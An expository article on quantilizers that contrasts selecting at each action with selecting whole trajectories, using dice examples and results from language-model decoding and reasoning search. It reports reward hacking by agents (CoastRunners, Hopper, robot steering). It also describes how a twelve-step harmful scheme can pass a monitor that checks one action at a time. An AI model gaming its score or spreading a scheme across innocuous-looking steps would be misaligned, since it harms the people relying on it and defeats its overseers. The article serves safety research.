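# Quantilizing each action or the whole trajectory: compounding optimization and consistency over time

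## Quantilizers and decisions made in sequence

A quantilizer is a decision-making agent that AI safety researchers have proposed as an alternative to agents that always pick the highest-scoring option. It starts from a trusted source of options, such as the things a human might do in its place, ranks them by some score, and picks one at random from the best fraction q (the top 10% if q = 0.1). Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the idea in an online post in September 2015 and in a paper for a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference. *Quantilization*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

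Taylor's definition covers a single decision. Most agents of interest make many decisions, each depending on what came before, and the definition doesn't specify how to apply the fraction q to them. An agent can restrict itself to the best fraction q of its options at every step, or choose once from the best fraction q of complete courses of action. The two procedures produce different behaviour and have different guarantees.

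### The trouble with maximizing a flawed score

The proxy utility is the score by which an agent ranks its options, and it only stands in for what the designer wants. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lists cases where the difference between the two mattered. A learning agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners kept circling to hit the same boost because that scored better than finishing the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to move fast grew large legs and fell over.

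These are instances of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the law depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps between them occur. When the tail is long, optimizing the measure can damage the goal. For example, if a score is nearly right for ordinary options but far too high for a few strange ones, the strange ones rank at the top and a maximizer chooses one of them.

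MIRI's standard example is an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Human traders mostly don't cause crashes, so their ordinary behaviour contains information missing from the agent's score. Carey turns this into an assumption that anything the designer leaves out of the explicit reward must show up in the demonstrations. A quantilizer uses the demonstrations as its base distribution, the trusted distribution over options from which it starts, and uses the proxy utility only to choose which part of that distribution to keep.

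### The definition

Let γ(a) be the probability of option a under the base distribution and U(a) its proxy utility (its expected proxy utility, if the outcome is uncertain). Choose q between 0 and 1. List the options from best to worst by U and go down the list, adding up their base probabilities, until the total reaches q. The option at which this happens is the cutoff option. Write G for the total base probability of everything listed before it. The q-quantilizer then chooses with these probabilities:

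- Q(a) = γ(a)/q for every option listed before the cutoff option;
- Q(a) = 1 − G/q for the cutoff option itself;
- Q(a) = 0 for everything after it.

If the options are the six faces of a fair die and the score is the number on the face, a ½-quantilizer picks 4, 5 or 6 with probability 1/3 each and averages 5, compared with 3.5 for the base distribution. With q = ¼, the top quarter of the probability covers all of face 6 and half of face 5, so the agent picks 6 with probability 2/3 and 5 with probability 1/3. At q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards 0 it approaches a maximizer restricted to options the base distribution might have produced.

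A quantilizer needs a rule for ties at the cutoff, since options with equal scores have no natural order. Carey allows any order. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) instead divide the leftover probability among the tied options in proportion to their base probabilities. Suppose one option has score 9 and base probability 0.1, two options tie at score 8 with base probabilities 0.1 and 0.3, and the rest score lower. A 0.2-quantilizer gives the top option probability ½ and has ½ left over. Sharing in proportion gives the tied options 0.125 and 0.375. Under an arbitrary order, whichever comes first gets the whole ½ and the other gets nothing. Expected proxy utility is 8.5 either way, so the rule affects only which of the tied options the agent favours.

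One can approximate a quantilizer without knowing the base distribution γ in closed form. Drawing 1,000 samples from γ, ranking them, and picking one of the best 100 at random gives a result close to a 0.1-quantilizer.

### What the cutoff guarantees

Taylor's paper established three things about this agent, and each has a short proof.

**No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution.** Q(a) is exactly γ(a)/q for options above the cutoff and zero for options below it. The running total reaches q at the cutoff option, so that option's base probability is at least q − G, where G is the total base probability of the options above it. Dividing by q gives γ(a)/q ≥ 1 − G/q = Q(a). Sharing among tied options respects the same limit, because the tied options together have base probability at least q − G.

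MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, applied this to an old worry about satisficing, the policy of settling for any option that is good enough. A satisficing agent might build a maximizer and hand over the job, since the maximizer's results would surely be good enough. The base distribution limits how often a quantilizer can do that. If humans in its position would delegate to a maximizer one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most one time in ten thousand.

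**The expected value of any non-negative hidden cost rises at most 1/q-fold.** Let c(a) ≥ 0 be some harm that the proxy utility ignores. Multiply the inequality Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q by c(a) and add up over all options:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times the base distribution's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if nobody knows what the cost is. If the 6 on the die has a hidden cost of 12, the expected cost is 2 for the base distribution, 4 for the ½-quantilizer, and 12 for a maximizer, which always picks the 6.

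How much the bound protects against disaster depends on how unlikely disaster is under the base distribution. A hundredfold increase may be tolerable if the chance starts at one in a billion, but if it starts at one in a hundred, the bound allows disaster to become certain.

The guarantee also depends on c never being negative. Suppose the base distribution has two equally likely options, one with a hidden benefit of 100 and one with a hidden cost of 100, so the average hidden cost is zero. If the proxy utility ranks the harmful option first, a ½-quantilizer picks it every time and loses 100, although the guarantee would cap its expected loss at twice the base average, which is still zero. Carey extended the guarantee to cover hidden rewards up to a ceiling C. If the demonstrations lose at most k on average through hidden effects, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected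 proxy utility minus k/q minus C(1 − q)/q. In the two-option case, with k = 0, C = 100 and q = ½, this bound is 100 below the proxy score, which is exactly what the agent loses. Without a ceiling on hidden rewards, the guarantee disappears. Carey shows that if hidden rewards have a floor and no ceiling, either plain imitation or plain optimization has the better guarantee, and if they have neither, only imitation has one. MIRI noted the same weakness, reporting that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad.

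**Among all strategies that respect the 1/q limit, the quantilizer gets the most proxy utility.** Let S be any other strategy with S(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every option, and let u be the proxy utility of the cutoff option. Where U(a) is above u, the quantilizer is already at the limit, so Q(a) − S(a) ≥ 0. Where U(a) is below u, Q(a) is zero, so Q(a) − S(a) ≤ 0. Every product (Q(a) − S(a))(U(a) − u) is therefore zero or positive, and so is their sum. Since Q and S both add up to 1, the terms in u cancel, which leaves

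Σ Q(a)U(a) − Σ S(a)U(a) ≥ 0.

For the die with q = ½, each face can have probability at most 1/3, so the highest possible average roll is 5.

To guarantee the cost bound for every possible cost function, a strategy must limit how much likelier it makes each option, because a limit on the overall departure from the base distribution is not enough. Suppose a strategy makes just one option, a, more than 1/q times likelier than the base distribution does. Let the hidden cost be 1/γ(a) on that option and zero everywhere else. The expected cost is then 1 under the base distribution and more than 1/q under the strategy. Carey points out that many familiar methods violate the limit on each option. When the options form a continuum, each has base probability zero, so any algorithm that settles on a single best action can incur unlimited hidden losses, even if it chose that action by a weighted sum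 of score and resemblance to the demonstrations.

### Sequences and distance from the base

A two-roll dice game shows most of what changes when an agent acts more than once. The base policy rolls a fair die twice. Each face counts as an action, so an agent may favour some faces over others, and it sees the first face before the second roll. The proxy utility is the sum of the two faces, which averages 7 under the base policy.

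A *trajectory* is a complete sequence of states and actions. Here it is an ordered pair of faces, such as (3, 6). There are 36 such pairs, each with base probability 1/36. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. The base policy gives every face probability 1/6 whatever the history. Another policy might roll fairly the first time and then always repeat that face.

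The *density ratio* of an outcome is how many times more likely the agent is to produce it than the base distribution is. The repeating policy produces (3, 3) with probability 1/6 instead of 1/36, so that trajectory has a density ratio of 6, while (3, 4) has a density ratio of 0. Yet each face still comes up one time in six on each roll, so counting faces alone would not reveal the difference.

The literature often summarizes the density ratio in two ways. The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average logarithm of the density ratio, weighted by the agent's own probabilities. The *max-divergence*, or Rényi divergence of infinite order, is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. For example, if an agent choosing a single roll picks 6 half the time and each other face one time in ten, its density ratios are 3 for the 6 and 0.6 for each other face. With natural logarithms, the KL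 divergence is ½ log 3 + ½ log 0.6, about 0.29, and the max-divergence is log 3, about 1.10. The KL divergence never exceeds the max-divergence, because an average cannot exceed a maximum.

A quantilizer's KL divergence and max-divergence are equal when its cutoff doesn't split a tie or a single option. Everything the agent picks then has density ratio exactly 1/q, so the average and the maximum of the logarithm both equal log(1/q). For the ½-quantilizer on one die, that is log 2, about 0.69. If the cutoff splits an option, the KL divergence is a little lower than the max-divergence. For example, the ¼-quantilizer picks 6 twice as often as 5, and has a KL divergence of about 1.16 and a max-divergence of log 4, about 1.39.

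For agents that aren't quantilizers, the KL divergence from the base distribution can be much smaller than the max-divergence. Suppose an action has base probability one in a million, and an agent takes it one time in a hundred but otherwise behaves like the base distribution. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, but the max-divergence is log 10,000, or about 9.2, and a harm that follows only from that action becomes 10,000 times more frequent. The quantilizer's cost bound relies on a bound on max-divergence, which a small KL divergence does not guarantee.

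This matters because many methods limit KL divergence instead. Like quantilizers, these methods are *soft optimizers*, agents that improve on a base distribution by a limited amount rather than maximizing fully. An agent that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty ends up multiplying each option's base probability by an exponential of its reward and rescaling. This is called exponential tilting, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives the formula.

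### A fraction of what?

Taking the best half of what the base policy does in the dice game can mean two things. A *per-step quantilizer* applies the cutoff to the faces at each roll, so with q = ½ it never picks a 1, 2 or 3. A *whole-trajectory quantilizer* applies the cutoff once, to the 36 pairs, and keeps the half with the highest sums.

The pair (3, 6) has a sum of 9, which puts it in the top half of pairs, so the whole-trajectory quantilizer produces it twice as often as the base policy does. The per-step quantilizer never produces it, because it discards a 3 on the first roll regardless of what might follow. It produces each of its remaining pairs four times as often as the base policy does, rather than the two times that q = ½ suggests, because the density ratios of the two rolls multiply.

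The one-shot theory gives no reason to prefer one of these agents over another. Each makes its cuts as the definition requires, and the three results hold for each cut taken by itself. The agents differ in what counts as an option, and therefore in the kind of hidden cost that the bound covers. When Carey tested quantilization on control tasks and a pinball video game, he had to decide what the options were before he could apply the theory. He treated whole policies as the options and the return over a complete episode as the score.

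MIRI reported that, according to the analysis in Taylor's paper, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. It left open whether some variant could fix this.

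## Quantilizing each action separately

A per-step quantilizer stays within the 1/q limit at every action, but it can make a whole trajectory far more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does. In the dice game with q = ½, its sum averages 10, compared with 7 for the base policy, but it makes every pair it can roll four times as likely. Suppose a double six has a hidden cost of 36 and every other pair costs nothing. The base policy's expected cost is then 1. The one-shot guarantee for q = ½ would cap the agent's expected cost at 2, but the per-step quantilizer's is 4.

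### Why the ratios multiply

Write hₜ for everything that happened before step t, and aₜ for the action at step t. The probability of a trajectory under the base policy is the product of the probabilities of its actions, γ(aₜ | hₜ), and the probabilities of the environment's responses to them. For the per-step quantilizer, Q(aₜ | hₜ) replaces γ(aₜ | hₜ). The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy produced it, so its factors cancel in the density ratio of the trajectory, which leaves

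Q(a₁ | h₁)/γ(a₁ | h₁) × Q(a₂ | h₂)/γ(a₂ | h₂) × … × Q(a_T | h_T)/γ(a_T | h_T).

Each of the T factors is at most 1/q, so the product is at most (1/q)^T, or q^(−T). This bound is 4 for two rolls at q = ½ and a trillion for twelve steps at q = 0.1.

Selection is easier to count in bits, where each bit halves the set of options. A cutoff at q is log₂(1/q) bits of selection, which is 1 bit for q = ½ and about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so T steps allow up to T × log₂(1/q) bits. Twelve steps at q = 0.1 allow about 40 bits, enough to single out one option in a trillion.

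A quantilizer with n bits does roughly as well as a maximizer that can send only one n-bit message. An n-bit message is enough to identify the best of 2ⁿ random draws from the base distribution. That draw usually lies near the top 1/2ⁿ of the distribution. A per-step quantilizer is then like a maximizer that can send a new n-bit message at every step.

q^(−T) is an upper bound, and many agents will stay well below it. No action can become more than 1/γ(a) times as likely as it was, because its probability can't exceed 1. If the base policy takes each of two options half the time, a 0.1-quantilizer always takes the better one and gains 1 bit, less than the maximum of 3.3. A step where the base policy always takes the same action adds nothing. The total therefore depends on how many of the T steps involve a real choice.

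### Twelve ordinary steps

Suppose a harmful scheme takes twelve steps. At each step, if the base policy has taken all the scheme's earlier actions, it takes the next one with probability 0.1, and that action has the highest proxy utility of those available. The base policy completes the scheme with probability 0.1¹², or one in a trillion. A per-step quantilizer with q = 0.1 completes it every time, because the top tenth of the base distribution at each step contains only that action.

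Someone who monitored this agent one action at a time would see nothing strange, because a human in its place would take each action one time in ten. Taking all twelve in a row is strange, but the agent never compares the whole sequence with what the base policy would do. A whole-trajectory quantilizer with q = 0.1 would complete the scheme at most ten times in a trillion.

The designer can restore the limit of 10 on the whole trajectory by using a much weaker cutoff at each step. With twelve steps, the fraction has to be 0.1^(1/12), about 0.825, so the agent discards only the worst 17.5% of its options each time. At each step, the scheme's next action then has probability 0.1/0.825, or about 0.12, and the whole scheme has probability 10^(−11). However, the designer must know the number of steps in advance, and the weaker cutoffs usually gain less proxy utility than a single cutoff on complete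 trajectories would.

### Splitting one choice into several

The number of steps depends partly on how the task is described. Suppose an agent picks a number from 000 to 999, the base distribution is uniform, and higher numbers score better. If it picks the whole number at once with q = 0.1, it returns a random number from 900 to 999. If it picks the first digit and then the other two together, it returns a random number from 990 to 999. If it picks digit by digit, it returns 999. The options, scores and q are the same in all three cases, but the largest density ratio rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000.

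Splitting decisions into smaller steps strengthens this effect. If an agent reaches its decision through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the base policy gives either answer with equal probability, then any q of ½ or less keeps only the better answer to each question. The agent then maximizes over everything the questions can distinguish, and it is the same agent whether q is ½ or 0.1.

The one-shot definition doesn't specify where one action ends and the next begins. When a model writes a letter, the designer could count each word, each paragraph, or the entire letter as one action. The base distribution over letters is the same in all three cases, but quantilizing each action separately produces three different agents. An adversary who could add decision points could therefore manipulate the agent.

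### What the agent assumes about later steps

To rank an action by its proxy utility, an agent has to assume how it will act afterwards. This assumed behaviour is called the *continuation*. The choice of continuation affects the ranking in most problems, but not in the dice game, where the second roll adds the same expected amount whatever the first face was.

Suppose the agent can either take a sure 4.2 points or roll a die for its points, and the base policy takes each option half the time. A ½-quantilizer takes whichever option ranks higher. If the base policy makes the later roll, the die averages 3.5 points, so the agent takes the sure 4.2. If another ½-quantilizer makes the roll, it keeps only 4, 5 and 6, so the die averages 5 points and the agent rolls. An agent that assumes the base policy will make the roll, when it would in fact quantilize the roll itself, gets 4.2 points instead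 of an expected 5.

The continuation also determines whether the agent ever starts the twelve-step scheme. Above I assumed that the scheme's next action always ranks top. Suppose instead that the scheme gives no reward until it is complete, and then gives a reward of a million. If the continuation is the base policy, the first action leads to completion with probability 10^(−11), which adds only 0.00001 to its score, so any ordinary action with a larger advantage than that will rank above it. If the continuation is quantilized, we can calculate backwards from the end. The twelfth action gives a reward of a million, so it ranks top and the agent will certainly take it if it gets that far. The eleventh action is then worth a million too, and so on back to the first.

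A base-policy continuation therefore gives some protection against long schemes that raise the score only at the end. It gives none if the scheme is short, or if each step raises the score a little by itself.

Researchers who steer language models have to settle this question in practice. A language model samples each token (a word or piece of a word) from a distribution that depends on the text so far. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a separate scorer to estimate the expected reward of a half-written response if the original model finished it, so they assumed the base policy would write the rest. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) defined the value of a partial solution by whether any continuation reaches a correct answer. This assumes the best possible continuation,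 under which the die above would be worth 6.

*GPRM* (2026) describes a third approach, which samples the continuation. At each step, the model writes eight complete solutions that continue from the work so far. A scoring model judges each candidate's next step together with the rest of its solution. The search keeps one step judged correct, discards everything after it, and repeats from there. This avoids estimating the value of an unfinished solution, but the model has to write eight complete solutions for every step it keeps.

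### When the limit survives, and when it fails

There is one important case where quantilizing each action separately is safe. Suppose the agent plays T games, and nothing it does in one game affects the options, the base distribution or the costs in any other. Let the total hidden cost be the sum of the costs in the individual games, none of them negative. Write Bₜ for the base policy's expected cost in game t, and Aₜ for the agent's. The one-shot guarantee applies to each game by itself, so Aₜ ≤ Bₜ/q. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the agent's total expected cost is

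A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T ≤ B₁/q + B₂/q + … + B_T/q = (B₁ + B₂ + … + B_T)/q.

The result no longer depends on the number of games. If each 6 in the dice game has a hidden cost of 12, the expected total cost is 4 under the base policy and 8 under the per-step ½-quantilizer, twice as much. The density ratio of a pair of rolls is still 4, but because the cost adds up roll by roll, its expected total depends only on how often each face appears.

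The proof uses both assumptions, and the double six from the start of this section violates the second. Its cost of 36 depends on the two rolls jointly, so it is not a sum of separate costs. The same problem could arise in stock trading if an agent quantilizes each day's orders separately. The total harm stays within the limit if the harm on any day depends only on that day's orders, but it can exceed the limit if a crash happens only when the agent trades in the same direction for many days in a row.

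The proof also fails when costs add up but early actions change which situations the agent gets into. Let d(s) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step t, and b(s) the same probability for the base policy. Let k(s) be the expected cost, at that step, of acting as the base policy does in state s. The base policy's expected cost at step t is

Σ b(s)k(s),

and the most the one-shot guarantee can establish for the agent is

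(1/q) Σ d(s)k(s).

Finishing the proof would require replacing d(s) with b(s). This is valid in separate games, where actions don't influence the state and so d(s) = b(s). When actions do influence the state, reaching s at step t involves t − 1 earlier actions, each up to 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, so d(s) can be as large as b(s) × q^(−(t−1)). The expected cost at step t can then reach q^(−t) times the base policy's.

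A two-step example shows this. Say the base policy logs in to a live database instead of a test copy one time in ten, and once there it deletes the records one time in ten, at a cost of 100. Its expected cost is 1. If the proxy utility ranks each of these actions first at its step, a per-step 0.1-quantilizer deletes the live records every time, and its expected cost is 100. Once in the live database, the agent is ten times as likely as the base policy to delete the records, which its limit allows, but it is also in the live database ten times as often. Limiting how often the agent visits each state would fix the proof.

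In online discussions of quantilizers, AI safety researchers commonly object that a policy can consist of individually likely actions and still be very unlikely as a whole. They worry that repeated quantilizing produces an agent with its own aims, which it pursues by picking whichever human-like behaviours serve them. One reply is that the problem disappears if the space of policies factorizes, meaning that it splits into parts that don't interact. That is true, as with the separate games, but such splits are presumably rare.

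A more hopeful reply is that an approximate split might be good enough. The inequality above gives this some support. If the agent's earlier actions at most double the probability of any state, the expected cost rises by a factor of at most 2/q. But I don't know of a general method for showing that a given problem has this property.

Another suggestion is to generate plans step by step and randomly reject some of them to restore the whole-trajectory quantilizer's distribution. This can only work if the step-by-step generator can produce every plan in that distribution. A per-step ½-quantilizer can't, because it never rolls (3, 6), which the whole-trajectory ½-quantilizer sometimes does. The generator would need a softer rule that leaves all of those plans possible. The agent could then calculate how often to reject each plan, since it can work out the plan's probability under both distributions.

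### Selecting whole episodes and whole responses

Because Carey treated whole policies as the options, his experiments avoided compounding. He trained neural networks to imitate only the top fraction of complete demonstrations. He had 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car (in which a car must get out of a valley), 3,835 for Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and 380 for a pinball video game. In all three tasks, the quantilizers beat agents trained to maximize the proxy. In Hopper, where the proxy was how far the robot leaned forward, the maximizer leaned forward and fell over.

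On Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01, which kept about 38 demonstrations, did much better than plain imitation, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on Mountain Car and pinball. Carey pointed out that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas his networks only approximated one from samples. He did not test a cutoff on each action, so these experiments don't show how much it mattered whether the cutoff applied to actions or trajectories.

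Most of the evidence on that question comes from language models, where the standard method is *best-of-K* sampling. A language model produces K responses to a prompt, and the one scored highest by a reward model (a model trained to score responses) is selected. This method is closely related to quantilizing. Because the selected response must be among the K draws, best-of-K makes no response more than K times as likely as the base model does, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/K. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most log K − (K − 1)/K, somewhat less than the quantilizer's log K, because sometimes all K draws are mediocre.

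Selecting among whole responses can still lower quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect reward harder must eventually lower true quality, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that quality rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. In the second paper's tests, penalizing atypical responses removed the decline. The 1/q bound limits the damage a bad score can do, but it doesn't ensure that a smaller q gives better results.

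### Selecting blocks of text

In controlled decoding, Mudgal and colleagues applied the same selection to pieces of a response. Their blockwise best-of-K draws K continuations of a fixed number of tokens, keeps the highest-scoring one, and repeats from there until the response is complete. This is ordinary best-of-K when one block covers the whole response, and it becomes close to a per-step quantilizer when the blocks are short.

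Mudgal and colleagues reported that blockwise selection reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-K while drawing up to ten times fewer samples at a time. They tested this with PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, using rewards for response length, helpfulness and harmlessness, and summary quality. Readers also see text sooner, since the model only has to finish a block before showing it.

Their bound on the KL divergence shows where the extra reward comes from. It is the best-of-K bound multiplied by the number of blocks. For a response of 256 tokens and K = 4, the limits are:

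| Block length | Number of blocks | Largest possible density ratio | KL divergence at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 1 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 64 tokens | 4 | 256 | 2.5 |
| 16 tokens | 16 | about 4.3 billion | 10.2 |
| 1 token | 256 | about 10^154 | 163 |

These are upper bounds, and the actual KL can be much lower, particularly for single tokens, because the next token is often nearly certain. But Mudgal and colleagues restricted their comparisons to KL values below 10, because above that the models show significant signs of overfitting to the reward. With blocks of 16 tokens, only four candidates per block are enough to push the bound above 10.

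*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared these two block lengths directly, on 1,024 prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Blockwise selection with 16-token blocks and K = 4 scored higher on worst-case reward than choosing the best of 16 complete 256-token responses, while generating a quarter as much text (about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000). The upper bound on a response's density ratio was 4.3 billion for blockwise selection and 16 for whole-response selection. Both methods selected for this reward, so the result is good evidence that blockwise selection optimizes the score more strongly, but it doesn't establish that the responses were better by any independent standard.

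The method is efficient because a few candidates per block represent a huge number of complete responses. With four candidates for each of 16 blocks, the selection acts on 4¹⁶ possible combinations, most of which the model never writes out. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) makes this point and compares the method to a simple tree search.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) quantifies the effect in a simple case where a sequence consists of m independent symbols and its reward is the average of their rewards. The number of samples needed to raise the average by a fixed amount grows exponentially with m when selecting whole sequences, but doesn't depend on m when selecting symbol by symbol.

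Coin flips illustrate the difference between selecting each action and selecting whole trajectories. Suppose heads is worth 1 and tails 0, so a string of 100 fair flips averages 0.5 per flip. If the agent draws two flips for each position and keeps the better one, it gets heads three-quarters of the time and averages 0.75, using 200 flips in total. A string of 100 fair flips contains 75 or more heads about once in 3.5 million tries, so an agent that selects among whole strings would need millions of them to do as well. Selecting at each position makes the all-heads string about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as likely as it was, while choosing the best of 3.5 million strings can't raise any string's probability by more than a factor of 3.5 million. Real text isn't a series of independent flips, and its quality isn't a sum over words, as the paper acknowledges. Still, the arithmetic is the same as in the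 twelve-step scheme, viewed here as a way to get a high score.

### Selecting steps of reasoning

Math problems provide a better test because their answers can be checked. Here the usual unit is a reasoning step, and a *process reward model* (PRM) scores each one. Step-level search draws several candidate next steps, keeps those the PRM rates highest, and continues from them.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, proved that errors in this process compound. At each step the search has some viable candidates, meaning partial solutions that can still lead to the right answer, and often many more dead ends. The PRM's rating of each contains random error, so with enough dead ends, one is likely to be rated above every viable candidate by chance. Once the search has kept only dead ends, it can't recover.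 If the chance of losing every viable candidate is at least δ at each step, the chance of still having one after T steps is at most (1 − δ)^T. With a 5% chance of loss per step, that is at most 36% after twenty steps.

This is a product over steps, like the one for density ratios, but it describes a different failure. The theorem assumes that errors are random and independent across candidates, whereas the hidden costs that quantilizers are meant to limit need not be random. An error that consistently favours the same kind of bad step would mislead the search more systematically, and Joo and Klabjan treat such correlated errors separately.

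Their measurements are less dramatic than the theorem might suggest. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, they compared step-level beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at once, with choosing the best complete solution:

| Model | Number of parallel solutions | Best complete solution | Step-level search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% |
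| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% |

Only the first row has a gap of more than one percentage point (five problems). So step-level search mostly ties with the simpler method here, even though it selects many more times. The researchers then changed the selection rule to also penalize keeping near-duplicates, reasoning that similar partial solutions share the same scoring errors. This raised the last figure in the table from 66.4% to 70.2%. It also made the search less sensitive to noise. When they added substantial random noise to the PRM's ratings in a smaller test, accuracy fell by 12.7% of its original value under the ordinary rule and by 1.4% under the new one.

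Cinquin and colleagues found much the same on a wider range of problems. They tested a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and its matching PRM on 23 problem sets. Choosing among eight complete solutions by the PRM's rating of the last step gave 72.7% accuracy. Greedy step-by-step selection, which keeps a single partial solution, gave 71.6% with 6 candidates per step and 71.2% with 20. Beam search gave up to 71.9%. In a paired test, the greedy searches were significantly worse than whole-solution selection, but beam search was not. The differences are small, about a point, but the step-level methods also generated considerably more text.

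The correlation between the PRM's rating and whether the answer was correct was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. A step-level searcher commits to steps based on the early ratings, whereas selection among complete solutions can use only the final one. This is the continuation problem again, because the value of an early step depends on everything that might follow, and the PRM has to reduce all of that to a single number. Monte Carlo tree search, which runs the base model to the end of the solution and uses only the final ratings, had the best average rank of the tree-search methods, though its accuracy of 71.2% was slightly below that of beam search.

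How much selection per step is too much depends on how good the scorer is. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran beam search with two scorers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, using three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At width k, the search extends each of k partial solutions in k ways and keeps the best k of the k² results. One scorer was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model that wrote it, and the other was a PRM.

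With perplexity, going from width 1 to width 4 left one model's accuracy unchanged and cost the others 3.9 and 5.4 points. With the PRM, the same change gained 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points. Dalal and colleagues explain the difference with a formula for the largest useful number of candidates at each selection:

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²),

where Δ is how much better a correct candidate is than an incorrect one and σ is the size of the scorer's random error. When Δ equals σ, the formula gives fewer than 3 candidates. When Δ is three times σ, it gives about 91. The formula is deliberately cautious, because it assumes that only one candidate is correct.

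Choosing the highest-scoring of n candidates is roughly quantilizing with q = 1/n, so q should be larger at each step when the score is noisy. The PRM gains show that repeated selection can improve real outcomes when the score is good, which qualifies the compounding argument. Dalal and colleagues did not compare step-level search with selection among complete solutions.

Across the blockwise and mathematical experiments, selecting in small pieces wins easily when success is measured by the reward itself, but has little or no advantage when it is measured by correct answers. This is roughly what one would expect if the extra selection mostly raises the score. I would not put too much weight on this, because the tasks and scorers differ. The comparisons also match the methods by number of samples and not by density ratio, so they can't separate the effect of selecting in smaller pieces from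 the effect of selecting harder.

Robots are closer to the sequential agents that quantilizers were designed for, since each action changes the physical situation for the next one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. A verifier scored candidate actions for safety and task progress. Always taking the top-scoring candidate out of 75 led to reward hacking, where the score is high but the outcome is poor.

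The study also tested a softer rule that spreads probability over several high-scoring candidates at each decision. A parameter β sets how strongly the rule favours the top score, and very large values recover the original method of always taking the top candidate. Across 60 cases with ten repetitions each, moderate values gave better outcomes than the original method under both of the dynamics errors tested. No single value was best on both measures of success under every type of error, and the overall benefit was modest.

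## Quantilizing the whole trajectory at once

Applying a single cutoff to whole trajectories avoids the compounding, but a fair comparison with a per-step quantilizer requires giving both agents the same limit. The per-step ½-quantilizer's limit for two die rolls is 4, so it should be compared with the whole-trajectory quantilizer with q = ¼, which keeps the best 9 of the 36 pairs.

### The dice game at equal limits

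Six pairs have a sum of 10 or more. Four pairs have a sum of 9, but only three places remain. Dividing those places in proportion to the four pairs' base probabilities gives each pair three quarters of a place. The agent then produces each of the top six pairs with probability 1/9 and each of the four tied pairs with probability 1/12. Its average sum is 91/9, or about 10.11, compared with 10 for the per-step agent.

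| Pairs | Sum | Per-step, q = ½ | Whole trajectory, q = ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 8 | 1/9 | 0 |
| (3, 6) and (6, 3) | 9 | 0 | 1/12 each |
| (4, 5) and (5, 4) | 9 | 1/9 each | 1/12 each |
| the six best pairs | 10 to 12 | 1/9 each | 1/9 each |

The per-step agent accepts (4, 4) because a 4 is in the top half of the faces each time, even though the sum is only 8. The whole-trajectory agent ranks pairs only by their sums, so it rejects (4, 4) and sometimes produces (3, 6). Its average sum is only 0.11 points higher here, but the gap grows with the number of steps.

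### Carrying out one draw, one roll at a time

The simplest way to draw is to pick one of the kept pairs at random before the first roll and then play it. The agent can also choose face by face and produce exactly the same distribution.

Let V(h) be the chance that the base policy, continuing from the history h, ends with a pair that the agent keeps. A tied pair counts as three quarters kept. Before the first roll, V is 9/36, which equals q. The agent then chooses each action with probability

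Q(a | h) = γ(a | h) × V(h, a)/V(h),

which is the base probability of the action, times the chance of still ending in the kept set after it, divided by that chance before it.

If the first face is a 6, a second face of 4, 5 or 6 gives a kept pair and a 3 gives a tied one, so V rises to (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.75)/6 = 0.625. The probability of choosing a 6 first is therefore 1/6 × 0.625/0.25, or about 0.417. The other faces work the same way:

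| First face | V after it | Probability of choosing it | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.625 | 0.417 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.458 | 0.306 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 0.292 | 0.194 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.5 |
| 2 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The density ratio of a complete pair is the product of the ratios of its two rolls:

V(a₁)/q × V(a₁, a₂)/V(a₁) = V(a₁, a₂)/q.

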